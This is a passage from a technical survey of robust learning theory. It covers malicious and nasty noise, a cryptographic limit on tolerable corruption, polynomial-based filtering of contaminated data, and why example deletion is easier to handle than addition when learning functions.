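- 20 form ten contradictory pairs of their own.

After the contradictory pairs cancel, the remaining 9,600 examples are exactly the nasty adversary's dataset. The algorithm succeeds on the malicious adversary's data, so it also succeeds on this dataset. This argument requires a malicious adversary that sees the whole sample before choosing the false examples. Under ordinary malicious noise, the adversary sees only the earlier examples, but subsampling removes this difference.

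The factor of one half cannot be improved if one-way functions exist. With η = 4%, for example, a class can have a key side that contains 4.4% of the inputs. A nasty adversary replaces half of the key-side examples with copies of the other half with the labels flipped. This corrupts 2.2% of the sample, which is 0.55η, and pairs every remaining key-side label with its opposite, so no efficient learner can find the key.

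When a malicious adversary corrupts 4% of the sample, clean key-side examples still make up about 4.2% of it, and the adversary's false examples can cancel about 95% of these. An algorithm that ignores contradictions can still learn from the remaining examples, but it can't take a majority vote in each block, because the adversary could put slightly more false labels than true ones in about 95% of the blocks. Instead, the algorithm chooses each bit at random, with probabilities that depend on how many uncancelled examples support it. A block whose labels cancel then gives the right bit half the time, and an untouched block nearly always does. More than half of the bits are therefore right, which is enough to produce a short list of candidates with a suitable code.

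Blanc, Huang and colleagues leave open whether ignoring contradictions is ever a disadvantage for a natural class. They also ask which conditions on a class, rather than on an algorithm, bound the gap between the two noise rates.

### Filtering data with polynomials

One such condition is that low-degree polynomials approximate every function in the class. Klivans and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient for many common input distributions, including Gaussians and the uniform distribution on bit strings. They reach an error of 2η + ε under bounded contamination, which is nasty noise with a fixed limit of ηn replacements. The running time is polynomial in d if the required degree is constant.

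Researchers already knew that low-degree approximation was enough for learning when an adversary changes only labels. The method finds the low-degree polynomial with the smallest average absolute error on the examples and turns its values into labels. If a polynomial p fits the true function well, changing a fraction η of the labels increases its average error only by an amount proportional to η.

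This argument fails if the adversary can also choose inputs. For example, the polynomial p(x) = (3x − x³)/2 crudely approximates the sign of x near the origin, but p(100) = −499,850. A single false example at x = 100 therefore adds about 50 to the average error over 10,000 examples, and the fitting step might then reject p in favour of a much worse polynomial.

The algorithm of Klivans and colleagues therefore filters the inputs first. It uses a clean reference sample of unlabelled inputs from the known distribution and repeats three steps:

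1. Find a low-degree polynomial whose absolute value is small on average over the reference sample but whose average over the data is too large. If there is none, stop.
2. Choose a threshold such that inputs where the polynomial's absolute value exceeds it are at least R times as common in the data as in the reference sample, where R is a number set in advance.
3. Remove those inputs from the data.

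Only about one in R of the inputs removed in this way is clean. The algorithm works without being given p. Since p is close to +1 or −1 on most clean inputs, p² − 1 is small on average over them, and the filter ensures that its average over the remaining data is small too. False inputs on which p is very large therefore add little to the average error of p. The other false inputs each add at most a constant, for a total of order η, so fitting a polynomial works again.

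The filter's guarantee holds even if the adversary has deleted clean examples. Deletion adds at most η to the error, since the fitted function may be wrong on the missing examples. The fixed-distribution construction with the key side does not contradict this, because low-degree polynomials cannot approximate its pseudorandom labels. If they could, an efficient algorithm could predict those labels without the key.

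The table gives running times for an excess error of ε = 0.1. In the last column, the adversary can only add examples, up to as many as there are clean ones.

| Class and input distribution | Label changes only | Bounded contamination | Heavy additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces, Gaussian | d^O(log k) | d^O(log k) | d^O(k⁶) |
| Monotone functions, uniform bits | 2^Õ(√d) | 2^Õ(√d) | at least 2^Ω(d) |

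(A halfspace is the region on one side of a plane, and a monotone function never changes from +1 to −1 when an input bit increases. Õ hides logarithmic factors.) Earlier algorithms with near-optimal error under bounded contamination needed sandwiching polynomials, one never below the function and one never above it, with a small average gap between them. This is a stronger requirement than low-degree approximation, and dropping it makes the algorithms exponentially faster for both classes in the table. Heavy additions still require sandwiching polynomials.

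*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) notes that, for label changes, it is enough for the polynomials to approximate the function in average absolute error. The filtering theorem requires a small average squared error, which is a stronger condition. The running time of its algorithm can also grow quickly as ε shrinks, because a smaller ε requires higher-degree polynomials. For halfspaces over uniform bits, *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but its error under bounded contamination is a polynomial in η plus ε, instead of 2η + ε.

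### Why deletion is the easier half for functions

In distribution learning, every learnable class tolerates oblivious additions, while deletions can make a class unlearnable. In efficient distribution-independent learning of functions, by contrast, a learner that tolerates additions can also be made to tolerate deletions, with about η additional error.

Robustness to deletion depends on whether the surviving data still come from a source that the learner's guarantee covers. Deleting part of a distribution usually takes it outside the assumed class. Deleting labelled examples changes how often each input occurs, but f still gives the correct label for every surviving example. If the guarantee covers all input distributions, the surviving examples are ordinary clean data. The point masses discussed earlier tolerate deletion for the same reason.

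The two tasks also measure error differently. A learner of functions only has to label the deleted inputs, not estimate how often they occurred, and mislabelling them adds at most η to its error.

Fixing the input distribution removes this protection, and the resulting counterexample resembles the marker class. In both, the learner needs a small part of the data to interpret a much larger part, and the adversary attacks the small part. Once the marker is gone, no fixed sample size is enough to recover every hidden set in the marker class. In the class with the key side, however, a learner with unlimited time could still use the value-side examples to find a function close to the true one by trying every key.
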